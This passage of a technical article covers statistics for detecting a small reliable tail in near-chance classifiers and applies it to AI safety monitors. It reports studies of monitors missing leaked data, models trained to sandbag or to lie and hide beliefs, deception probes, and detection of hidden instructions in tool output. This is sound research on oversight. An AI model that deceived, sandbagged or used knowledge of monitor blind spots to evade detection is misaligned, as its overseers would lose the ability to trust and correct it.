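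This guarantee suits a user who wants to deploy a detector and must limit false alarms. A researcher who wants to show that the tail is empty should instead ensure that the true FPR is at least 0.1%, which requires a lower threshold. If the threshold is too strict, fewer positives will exceed it, and the tail will look emptier than it is at an FPR of 0.1%. The table shows which negative's score to use as the threshold for each purpose, at 95% confidence.

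| Negatives available | Threshold for an FPR of at most 0.1% | Threshold for an FPR of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | highest | 7th highest |
| 10,000 | 5th highest | 16th highest |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 118th highest |

With only 3,000 negatives, the true FPR at the seventh-highest score averages about 0.23%. A useless score would flag about three of 1,300 positives and pass less than half the time. With 100,000 negatives, the average FPR is about 0.12%, and a useless score would pass about 80% of the time. Negatives are often easy to obtain, so it makes sense to collect many more of them than positives.

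If the threshold and the TPR each have a 5% chance of error, the combined claim could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Using 97.5% confidence for each lowers this limit to 5% but requires a somewhat larger sample.

The binomial calculation also assumes independent items. A thousand essays by twenty students provide less information than a thousand essays by different students, because one student's unusual style could account for several of the highest scores. If pooling is a concern, the test has to pass within each group.

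### Searching over many thresholds

A researcher who does not know where a reliable subset might appear may want to check several thresholds. Testing four thresholds at the 5% level and reporting the best gives a false discovery up to 20% of the time. Testing each at the 1.25% level keeps the total at or below 5%. An equivalence claim needs no such correction if the score must pass at all four thresholds, but passing becomes less likely.

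#### Why uniform bands are too wide

Confidence bands cover every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) band extends a fixed distance above and below a measured distribution. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) gives this distance as √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)), where δ is the probability that the true distribution falls outside the band at any point. For 1,000 positives and 95% confidence, the distance is 4.3 percentage points. If the measured TPR is 1.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, the true TPR could be anywhere from 0 to 5.4%, even if the threshold's FPR were known exactly.

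A DKW band is far wider than the actual uncertainty when the TPR is near zero. With 1,000 positives, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for a TPR of 50% but 0.1 points for a TPR of 0.1%. A band of constant width has to be wide enough for the middle, so it is wider than necessary at the extremes, as *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) notes. To bring the upper edge below 0.5% when the measured TPR is 0.1%, a DKW band would need about 115,000 positives, compared with 1,300 for a confidence interval at a single threshold.

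According to *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023), dividing each deviation by its standard deviation produces a band whose width in the far tail shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln ln *n*)/*n*, much faster than the 1/√*n* of the DKW band, but the band is slightly wider than the DKW band in the middle.

Some methods avoid the problem by excluding both ends of the FPR range. The simultaneous bands in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) cover only FPRs from ε to 1 − ε, for a fixed ε above zero. If ε were 5%, such a band would provide no information about an FPR of 0.1%.

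#### Higher criticism

Higher criticism is a test for a small excess of extreme values. The statistician John Tukey introduced it with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and found 11 significant results at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested dividing the difference between the observed and expected shares of significant results by its standard deviation, which gives −0.43 in the story. A value of 2 or more would suggest that the results as a whole were not due to chance.

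Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended this comparison from a single significance level to a whole range and took the largest value. A researcher can apply it to a classifier by giving each positive a p-value equal to the FPR at that positive's score. The share of positives with a p-value below some level is then the TPR at that FPR. With *n* positives, the statistic is

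HC = max √*n* · (TPR − FPR) / √(FPR · (1 − FPR)),

where the maximum covers all FPRs up to a chosen limit, often 50%. It is the largest gap between the ROC curve and the diagonal, measured in standard deviations of what a random score would produce.

The table shows how this changes the weight of each part of the curve for dilution with *s* = 1% and 1,000 positives, assuming the researcher knows the FPRs exactly.

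| FPR | TPR | TPR − FPR | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 1.00 points | 10 |
| 1% | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 3.1 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.90 points | 0.95 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0.50 points | 0.32 |

The raw gap hardly changes between an FPR of 0.1% and one of 10%, but the standardised gap falls by a factor of ten.

Because the statistic is the maximum over many thresholds, it has to be larger than 2 to be convincing. A single positive with a tiny p-value can also make it very large by chance. In their later review, Donoho and Jin therefore recommend HC⁺, a version that leaves out p-values below 1/*n*. In their simulations, the critical value of HC⁺ at the 5% level was 3.17 for 1,000 p-values and 3.30 for 125,000, so it barely grows with sample size. At the 0.1% level, the critical value was about 5 for HC⁺ and about 30 for the original version.

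#### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin studied higher criticism with the mixture model from the discussion of dilution, in which a fraction ε of standard normal scores is shifted up by τ. To find the limits of any test, they made the fraction smaller and the shift larger as the number of scores grows:

ε = *n*^(−β) and τ = √(2*r* ln *n*).

Here β measures how rare the shifted scores are, and *r* measures how large the shift is. The interesting range of β is from 1/2 to 1, where there are fewer than √*n* shifted scores, so their effect on an average is smaller than the average's random variation. For ε = 1%, this holds for fewer than 10,000 scores, which is consistent with the poor power of AUROC in small evaluations.

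The detection boundary is the smallest *r* at which reliable detection is possible for a given β:

- for β between 1/2 and 3/4, *r* = β − 1/2;
- for β between 3/4 and 1, *r* = (1 − √(1 − β))².

Above the boundary, a likelihood-ratio test that uses the true values of ε and τ can tell the mixture from pure noise with an error rate that approaches zero as *n* grows, but every test fails below it. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without using the values of ε or τ.

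They also found that for smaller shifts in very large samples, the most informative threshold is 2τ, twice the shift itself, because unshifted scores become rare faster than shifted ones as the threshold rises. With a million scores, of which 0.1% are shifted by two standard deviations, the excess of scores above the threshold is about 3.2 standard deviations at a threshold of 2, about 4.4 at 3.4, and about 4.0 at 4. A researcher who looked only at the highest score would miss much of this evidence.

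Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extended the theory to scores that are not normal and to shifts that vary from item to item, and showed that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. They also describe a two-sided version for subsets that differ in spread as well as mean. This version is relevant to cancellation because both ends of the ranking may contain an excess of positives.

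The boundary applies to very large samples and may be a poor guide for evaluations, which may be too small. For *n* = 1,000 and ε = 1%, it corresponds to a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. A shift of 2 is above the boundary but would produce a gap of only about 1.4 standard deviations at an FPR of 0.1%, far below the critical value of 3.17. In one of Donoho and Jin's examples above the boundary, the expected gap was still below the approximate critical value with ten billion scores.

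#### When the negatives are also a sample

*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that earlier work on higher criticism assumed a known distribution for the unshifted scores. People who use a classifier almost never know the distribution of the negatives' scores and have to estimate it from a sample. A positive that outscores every sampled negative then has an estimated p-value of zero, which would make the statistic infinite.

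Sampling error in the negatives also weakens the evidence. In the dilution example, 11 positives above a threshold with a known FPR of 0.1% is 10 standard deviations more than expected. If the researcher has 1,000 negatives and finds one above the threshold, the difference of 10 has a standard deviation of about √12, so it is only 2.9 standard deviations above zero. This is significant for one threshold chosen in advance, but not after a search over thresholds that requires 3.17 standard deviations. Using 100,000 negatives would make the FPR estimate accurate to about 10% and recover most of the lost power.

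*Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) develops a version of higher criticism for this situation. For a family of bell-shaped distributions, the test performs about as well as a likelihood-ratio test, but again only in very large samples.

A practical way to obtain a p-value is to shuffle the class labels many times and recalculate the statistic after each shuffle. This accounts for sampling error in both classes if the items are independent. The choice of method can matter a lot. For a set of leukaemia gene data, Donoho and Jin calculated a p-value of about 0.00005 by assuming normal scores, but about 0.01 by shuffling the data.

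Higher criticism can show that the tail contains signal, but a result below the critical value does not rule signal out. The researcher still needs an upper bound on TPR to do that.

### One classifier or every classifier

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses AUROC to test whether a set of features is independent of a yes-or-no variable, such as membership of a protected group. The test relies on the fact that every classifier has an AUROC of 0.5 when the two classes are identical. If a classifier's AUROC on new data is clearly different from 0.5, the features and the variable are not independent. If it isn't, they may still be related in a way the classifier missed.

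#### What a trained distinguisher can show

Chen and Lei use the same idea to check whether a classifier's predicted probabilities are realistic. For each item, they draw a simulated label from the predicted probabilities. They then train a second classifier, the distinguisher, to tell simulated labels from real ones, using one part of the data for training and the other to measure its AUROC, *T*. In their experience, an even split works well. A more efficient version uses every item for both training and measurement in turn, but it is valid only if changing one training item has little effect on the distinguisher.

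The result is a lower confidence limit on how far the best possible AUROC exceeds 0.5:

δ_min = max(0, *T* − 0.5 − 1.645 · standard error).

The limit is valid even if the distinguisher is poor, but a poor distinguisher will probably give a low limit. With a standard error of 0.013, *T* must exceed 0.521 for the limit to be above zero, and a limit of zero does not rule out complete separability.

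Chen and Lei start from the hypothesis that the two distributions differ by no more than a tolerance, δ, and reject it only if the difference is clearly larger. This is therefore not an equivalence test, and failing to reject does not confirm that the distributions are close. Chen and Lei interpret a smaller δ_min as a sign of a better classifier, but it could also mean that the distinguisher was weaker or that the sample was smaller.

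The same design works in the tail. If 11 of 1,000 new positives exceed a threshold with an FPR of 0.1%, the exact lower 95% limit for TPR is about 0.6%. The best possible classifier must therefore detect at least about 0.6% of positives at that FPR. If only one positive exceeded the threshold, the researcher would learn very little about what other classifiers could do.

#### Chance-level answers despite available information

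Ferrara's experiment shows how much the result can depend on the classifier. The models' answers identified altered runs no better than chance, but a simple linear classifier using the same internal activations identified them with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. One model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence was lower in altered runs and distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.647.

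As a positive control, Ferrara also trained one model to report such alterations and ran it through the same evaluation. The model correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, which shows that the evaluation could detect a signal. Researchers testing for a tail could include a similar control by adding a known 1% of easily recognisable positives and checking that their procedure finds them.

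#### The oversight gap

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested language-model monitors on data whose separability was known by design. In each transcript, an assistant states a piece of personal information that a customer has asked for, and the monitor has to decide whether that information belongs to another customer. In one version, a coin flip decides which of two interchangeable values belongs to the customer. Transcripts with and without a leak then have the same distribution, so no monitor that reads only the transcript can do better than chance. All nine monitors performed at chance on this version.

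In another version, the leaked value has the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address, and the classes are completely separable. A 20-line program that checks whether the value is on the list for the requested field classified every case correctly. The nine monitors had an average balanced accuracy of 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Bigger or more capable models were not clearly better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

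Xu then added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field. The average for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. In the version with no signal, their average stayed at chance, as it had to. Lack of ability therefore did not cause most of the shortfall, but a researcher who had seen only the original results might have concluded that the transcripts contained little information.

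Even a good simple check can miss a signal it was not designed to find. In a third version, the leaked value was always one particular entry from the correct list. Anyone who knew which entry to look for could separate the classes completely, but the language models scored 49.8% and the 20-line check scored 50.0%.

Xu used synthetic transcripts and models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may do better on these tasks.

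The coin flip, if implemented correctly, proves that the classes are identical, which no number of chance-level classifiers can do. An earlier version of the data used handwritten pairs of values, and two language models rated all 40 scenarios impossible to solve from one transcript. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared, the leaked value was the larger or later one, an imbalance that would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000. Simple checks like this are useful before assuming that two classes are the same.

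### What to report

A report that a classifier has no signal in the tail should include:

- the FPR of interest and the largest TPR that would be too small to matter, with confirmation that the researcher chose both before seeing the scores;
- the number of independent positives and negatives, and which negatives set the threshold;
- the actual counts above the threshold, such as "2 of 1,300 positives", and the number of items tied at the highest score;
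- the exact upper confidence limit for TPR at the chosen FPR, and the probability that a useless score would have passed the test;
- AUROC with its confidence interval, and the margin if the report claims equivalence to chance;
- every threshold, score and transformation that the researcher tried, with any correction for the search;
- results for each relevant group and for the lowest scores as well as the highest;
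- the result of a positive control with a known subset of about the size that matters;
- the classifiers, input features and training runs that the conclusion covers, and any proof that extends it to other classifiers.

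## What a small reliable tail is worth to a monitor

A monitor that catches only 1% of harmful outputs may still be useful, because many monitors check hundreds of outputs from one source, such as a user account or a language model, and one or two reliable flags may be enough to identify the source. This works best if the outputs are independent. It fails if the flags come from a quirk of the test data, or if false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

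### Combining flags from one source

In the dilution example with *s* = 1%, AUROC is 0.505, and a threshold with an FPR of 0.1% has a TPR of 1.1%. Suppose a source produces 200 independent items, all positive or all negative. The monitor flags none of them with probability 0.989^200, or 11%, if the source is positive, and 0.999^200, or 82%, if it is negative. The table shows what happens if the monitor reports a source only after a certain number of flags.

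| Flags required | Positive sources reported | Negative sources reported | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 18% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.7% | 37 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.11% | 333 |

Scoring each source by its number of flags gives an AUROC of about 0.91. If the monitor instead replaced each item's score with the share of negatives below it and averaged these 200 values, the AUROC would be only about 0.57, because a positive source has about two recognisable items and the other 198 add noise.

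These figures assume that every item from a positive source is positive. If only one in ten is positive, the monitor flags 0.2% of the source's items on average, and the two-flag rule reports 6.1% of such sources.

### When the flags are correlated

If each of a source's *n* items has probability *p* of being flagged, the probability of at least one flag can be anywhere from *p* to *np* (or 1, if *np* is larger), as Gao (2026) explains in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. It is *p* if the monitor always flags all the items or none, and *np* if it never flags more than one. For the negative sources above, the range is 0.1% to 20%.

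Correlation within a source reduces the benefit of extra items. Suppose the 200 items are 20 independent groups of ten near-copies, and the monitor flags either all ten copies in a group or none. The two-flag rule then reports 20% of positive sources, instead of 65%, and 2.0% of negative ones.

Differences between negative sources can be worse. Suppose 1% of negative sources have a habit that triggers a flag on 10% of their items, and the monitor never flags the other 99%. The average FPR is still 0.1%, but nearly all the sources with the habit collect at least three flags. The three-flag rule therefore reports about 1% of negative sources instead of 0.11%, and requiring ten flags would hardly reduce that share.

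In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities during a test, and harmless models with distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to tell them apart, partly with probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The double negatives caused false positives, and more outputs from a model with that habit would probably have produced more false positives.

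Users of a monitor can account for correlation within a source by setting the threshold on whole sources instead of single items. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* for monitors that check a model's output step by step. They count a safe output as one false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold, and choose a threshold that keeps the share of safe outputs that raise a false alarm within a limit. This works however the steps are correlated, but the calibration outputs must come from the same distribution as the outputs monitored later. A user who requires two flags could apply the same method to the second most suspicious score in each output.

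### How separability grows with the number of samples

The best possible classifier gains from every additional independent sample unless the two classes are identical. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses this in response to Sadasivan and colleagues, who derived an upper limit on AUROC from the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. If a detector receives *n* independent texts, all from a human or all from a machine, the same limit applies with TV replaced by TV*ₙ*, the distance between the two kinds of collection.

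TV*ₙ* never falls as *n* grows, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast:

TV*ₙ* = 1 − exp(−*nC* + *o*(*n*)).

The term *o*(*n*) becomes negligible compared with *n*. *C* is the Chernoff information, which measures how easily repeated samples separate two distributions. For densities *m* and *h*, it is

*C* = −ln min ∫ *m*(*x*)^*t* · *h*(*x*)^(1−*t*) d*x*,

where the minimum is over *t* from 0 to 1.

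Their main theorem states that if a single text has a TV of δ, the best detector requires

*n* = Ω((1/δ²) · ln(1/(1 − *A*)))

texts to reach an AUROC of *A*. The symbol Ω means "at least of this order".

The proof uses a counting rule. Some set of texts has probability *p* under the human distribution and *p* + δ under the machine distribution. The detector counts how many of the *n* texts fall in this set and classifies them all as machine-written if the share exceeds *p* + δ/2. By a standard bound on such counts, each kind of error has probability at most exp(−*n*δ²/2), so TV*ₙ* is at least 1 − 2exp(−*n*δ²/2).

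This argument shows how many texts are enough, not how many are necessary. It also assumes that the best detector always reaches the upper limit on AUROC, although for some pairs of classes it reaches only the lower limit of 0.5 + TV*ₙ*/2. With the lower limit, the argument still shows that (2/δ²) · ln(1/(1 − *A*)) texts are enough. The order of growth is the same, so the conclusion that more texts help still holds.

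The number of items actually needed depends on how the classes differ. For δ = 0.01 and a target AUROC of 0.9, the corrected formula gives about 46,000. Under dilution with *s* = 1%, the best classifier needs only about 160, because one unmistakable item is enough. Under randomised response with the same TV, where positives answer "yes" 50.5% of the time and negatives 49.5%, it needs about 8,200. The single-item AUROC is 0.505 in both cases, but *C* is about 0.01 for dilution and 0.00005 for randomised response. A monitor that combines items therefore gains far more from a reliable tail than from a slight difference spread over all the items.

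A second theorem covers texts that are correlated within groups but independent between them. If group *j* has *c*ⱼ texts with dependence ρⱼ, the required number of texts rises with the sum of (*c*ⱼ − 1)ρⱼ. The proof works only if this sum is less than *n*δ/2, where *n* is the number of texts and δ is the TV. For groups of ten and a TV of 0.1, ρ must be below about 0.056, so the theorem gives no guarantee for strongly dependent texts.

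The experiments are less convincing than the basic argument. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the best achievable AUROC from word sequences in human and GPT-2 texts. Their estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But most six-word sequences are so rare that they would appear in only one of two small samples even if both came from the same source, which inflates the estimate.

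In another test, the AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. If the scores were independent and normal with equal spread, averaging *n* of them would give an AUROC of Φ(√*n* · Φ⁻¹(*A*)), where *A* is the AUROC with one text, or 0.81 for two texts. The actual gain was much larger, possibly because the classifier's training pairs included some of the test texts.

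### Membership inference on collections of documents

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of combining weak scores in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*. They attacked Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using texts from the Pile's training set as members and its held-out texts as non-members.

The attack splits each text into "paragraphs" of up to 2,048 tokens, short enough for the model to process at once. For each paragraph, it calculates ten features, such as how predictable the text is to the model, and combines them into a score with a linear classifier trained on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. It then runs a statistical test comparing the paragraph scores from a whole document or collection with those of known non-members, and uses the result as the overall score.

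The table shows AUROCs for the larger model. The last column applies the formula for averaging normal scores to the paragraph AUROC, assuming 500 independent scores.

| Source | Sentence | Paragraph | Document | 500 documents | Formula, 500 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.501 | 0.528 | 0.697 | 0.943 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia | 0.507 | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.844 | 0.90 |
| Hacker News | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.709 | 0.73 |

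The results are roughly what averaging many weak scores should produce. But the close match for arXiv may be a coincidence, because the paper also gives the paragraph AUROC as 0.557, which would predict a value above 0.99.

Combining documents did not always help. The AUROC for 500 documents was 0.497 on GitHub code and 0.55 on general web pages. Puerto and colleagues conclude that the method needs a paragraph AUROC above about 0.51.

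The results for collections are also less certain than they look. The Pile has only about 4,800 held-out arXiv papers, enough for nine non-overlapping collections of 500. Puerto and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 overlapping collections for each class. Any chance difference between the available members and non-members affects all of these collections, and nine non-overlapping negatives are far too few to measure an FPR of 1%. On Hacker News, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.34 over five runs, which is possible only if at least one run was below 0.5.

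The attack worked better on data from later training. After the smaller model had trained further on Wikipedia articles, AUROC was 0.577 for paragraphs and 0.997 for collections of 500. For a Phi-2 model trained to answer questions with written reasoning, AUROC was 0.793 for single questions and 0.993 for sets of 20. But when only half the questions in a set came from the training data, the attack detected the set about half the time.

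This is good evidence that a score with an AUROC of 0.52 on single items can still be useful. It is not evidence of a reliable tail, because the attack compares average scores and could succeed if every score shifted slightly. A version of the attack that counts extreme scores might do better if a few paragraphs are especially revealing.

### When the flags are of little use

A tail may exist only in the test set. Puerto and colleagues note that earlier studies of membership inference often chose non-members published after the model's training data ended. Attacks could then succeed by recognising newer topics, which would not work if members and non-members were the same age. A researcher can look for such artefacts by reading the flagged items, which are usually few, and can retest the classifier after removing any feature those items share.

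The flagged positives may also be the ones that matter least. A lie detector might catch only clumsy lies that any reader would notice. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a related problem. Researchers have to show that a model believes something else to prove that it is lying, so they can test detectors only on lies that some method can already reveal. A detector that catches 1% of the lies in a test may therefore catch none of the lies that existing methods can't reveal. Comparing the severity of flagged and missed positives would show whether the tail includes serious cases.

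Even when the tail is real, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms if positives are rare. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are positive. At a TPR of 1.1% and an FPR of 0.1%, the monitor flags about one positive and 1,000 negatives, so only about 0.1% of its flags are correct. Combining items from the same source helps here too. If one in 1,000 sources is positive and each has 200 independent items, about 25% of the sources the three-flag rule reports are positive.

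### Limiting the share of false flags

A user who wants to act only on confident flags can limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged items that are false alarms. An FDR limit requires stronger evidence when there are few detectable positives, whereas an FPR limit lets the monitor flag the same share of negatives however few positives there are.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues apply this idea in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. With scores arranged so that higher means more suspicious, the method has three steps:

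1. Give each test item a p-value, which is the number of calibration negatives that score at least as high, plus one, divided by the number of calibration negatives plus one.
2. Sort the *T* test items from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most α*k*/*T*, where α is now the FDR limit, and flag the first *k* items.

Suppose a user has 10,000 outputs, half of them positive, and 1% of the positives score above every negative. For the procedure to flag these 50 items with an FDR limit of 10%, their p-values must be at most 0.1 × 50 / 10,000, or 0.0005. This requires 1,999 calibration negatives, which make the smallest possible p-value 1/2,000. The procedure would then flag the 50 items and about five others, two or three of them negative. With only 500 calibration negatives, it would usually flag nothing. If only one of the 10,000 outputs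 were a separable positive, the user would need about 100,000 calibration negatives to be sure of flagging it.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average fraction of flags that are false over repeated batches, with a batch that has no flags counting as zero. If a monitor flags nothing in 95% of batches, all its flags in the other 5% could be false and its FDR would still be within a 5% limit. Users should therefore also check how often flags are correct.

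Zhao and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most α times the share of negatives among the test items. When they combined the method with the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.15 and half of the items negative, the measured FDR was 0.145. This is above the theorem's limit of 0.075, although they describe it as close to the guarantee. The discrepancy may be because the calibration scores came from the attacker's own models and the test scores from the target model, so the two sets of negatives may not have been comparable.

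### Certified thresholds and realised rates

Gao tested whether monitor thresholds meant to limit false alarms still do so on new data. The monitors used the internal activations of language models, sometimes with features of the visible text. They were tested on recognising high-stakes prompts and on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, or whether a browser agent would fail its task.

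For each monitor, Gao used calibration negatives to choose a threshold that would keep the true FPR below a limit with 95% confidence, similar to the certified thresholds described earlier. If a task had several scores, Gao used the highest. The table shows the FPR and TPR on the test data.

| Target of the monitor | AUROC | FPR / TPR with a 5% limit | FPR / TPR with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
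| High-stakes prompts | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| Hidden instructions | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 53% |
| Browser task failures | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The first row is a mild case of the opposite failure, in which a high AUROC conceals weak detection at low FPRs. It is milder than it seems because the realised FPR was far below the 5% limit. Gao had only 69 calibration negatives and had to use their highest score as the threshold. A TPR of 64% at an FPR of 0.7% is a lift of almost 100. The failure was much more serious in another monitor for hidden instructions, which had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 positive tasks at a 5% FPR limit.

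The hidden-instruction monitor in the table flagged 14 of 75 negative tasks, exceeding its 10% limit. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, this many false alarms would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. The distribution therefore probably changed, even though Gao had fixed the monitor and its threshold in advance. The browser monitor had only 23 independent calibration negatives, too few to certify either limit.

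A small tail is very sensitive to such changes. If the FPR in the 200-item example doubled to 0.2%, the two-flag rule would report 6.1% of negative sources instead of 1.7%. Users need fresh negatives after deployment to detect the higher FPR.

Gao also found that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions. Training the refusal monitor to maximise partial AUC for FPRs up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% FPR limit, its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell. A version designed for the 5% limit did worse, with a TPR of 57% instead of 72%. Gao had already seen the test results, so this experiment is only exploratory.

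### Evidence from monitors of deception and sandbagging

A limited search of 2025 and 2026 papers on deception probes, lie detectors and sandbagging found no monitor with both a near-chance AUROC and a reported TPR at an FPR of 1% or lower. The search did not cover training-data filters. The value of a hidden tail for monitoring language models therefore remains mostly theoretical.

It is easier to find cases where a high AUROC hides poor detection at low FPRs. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of positive trajectories (records of an agent's actions) at an FPR of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 37 positive trajectories, of which the probe caught 21 and 7. The FPR is calculated over single turns and the detection rate over whole trajectories, so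 at a 1% FPR, more than 1% of harmless trajectories may contain a false alarm.

Some studies use measures that could not reveal a tail. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure, along with the share of lies caught at a default threshold of 0.5, and leaves performance at low FPRs to future work.

The results of Cooney and colleagues come closest to the missing case. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a behaviour or belief and deny it when asked, and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they were lying. Existing detectors based on activations had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50, and those based on the probabilities of the model's answers had 0.52. A new activation probe reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there.

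A balanced accuracy of 0.50, like a chance-level AUROC, does not rule out a small reliable tail, but there are too few test questions to measure one in a single model. The test for models that hide a belief about the user's gender has 78 questions about gender and 80 control questions, so even one false alarm gives an FPR of 1.25%.

Cooney and colleagues also show how fragile results at low FPRs can be. An earlier deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a reported TPR of at least 96% at 1% FPR. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the TPR fell to 73.2%.

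Sandbagging is harder to study because the item to classify is often a whole model. Taylor and colleagues tested ten models in two games and say this is too few to estimate detection rates. In the first phase of the main game, the detecting team classified only one of five models correctly. Measuring an FPR of 1% for whole models would require at least 100 harmless models, with behavior varied enough to reveal the false alarms a monitor would raise in use.
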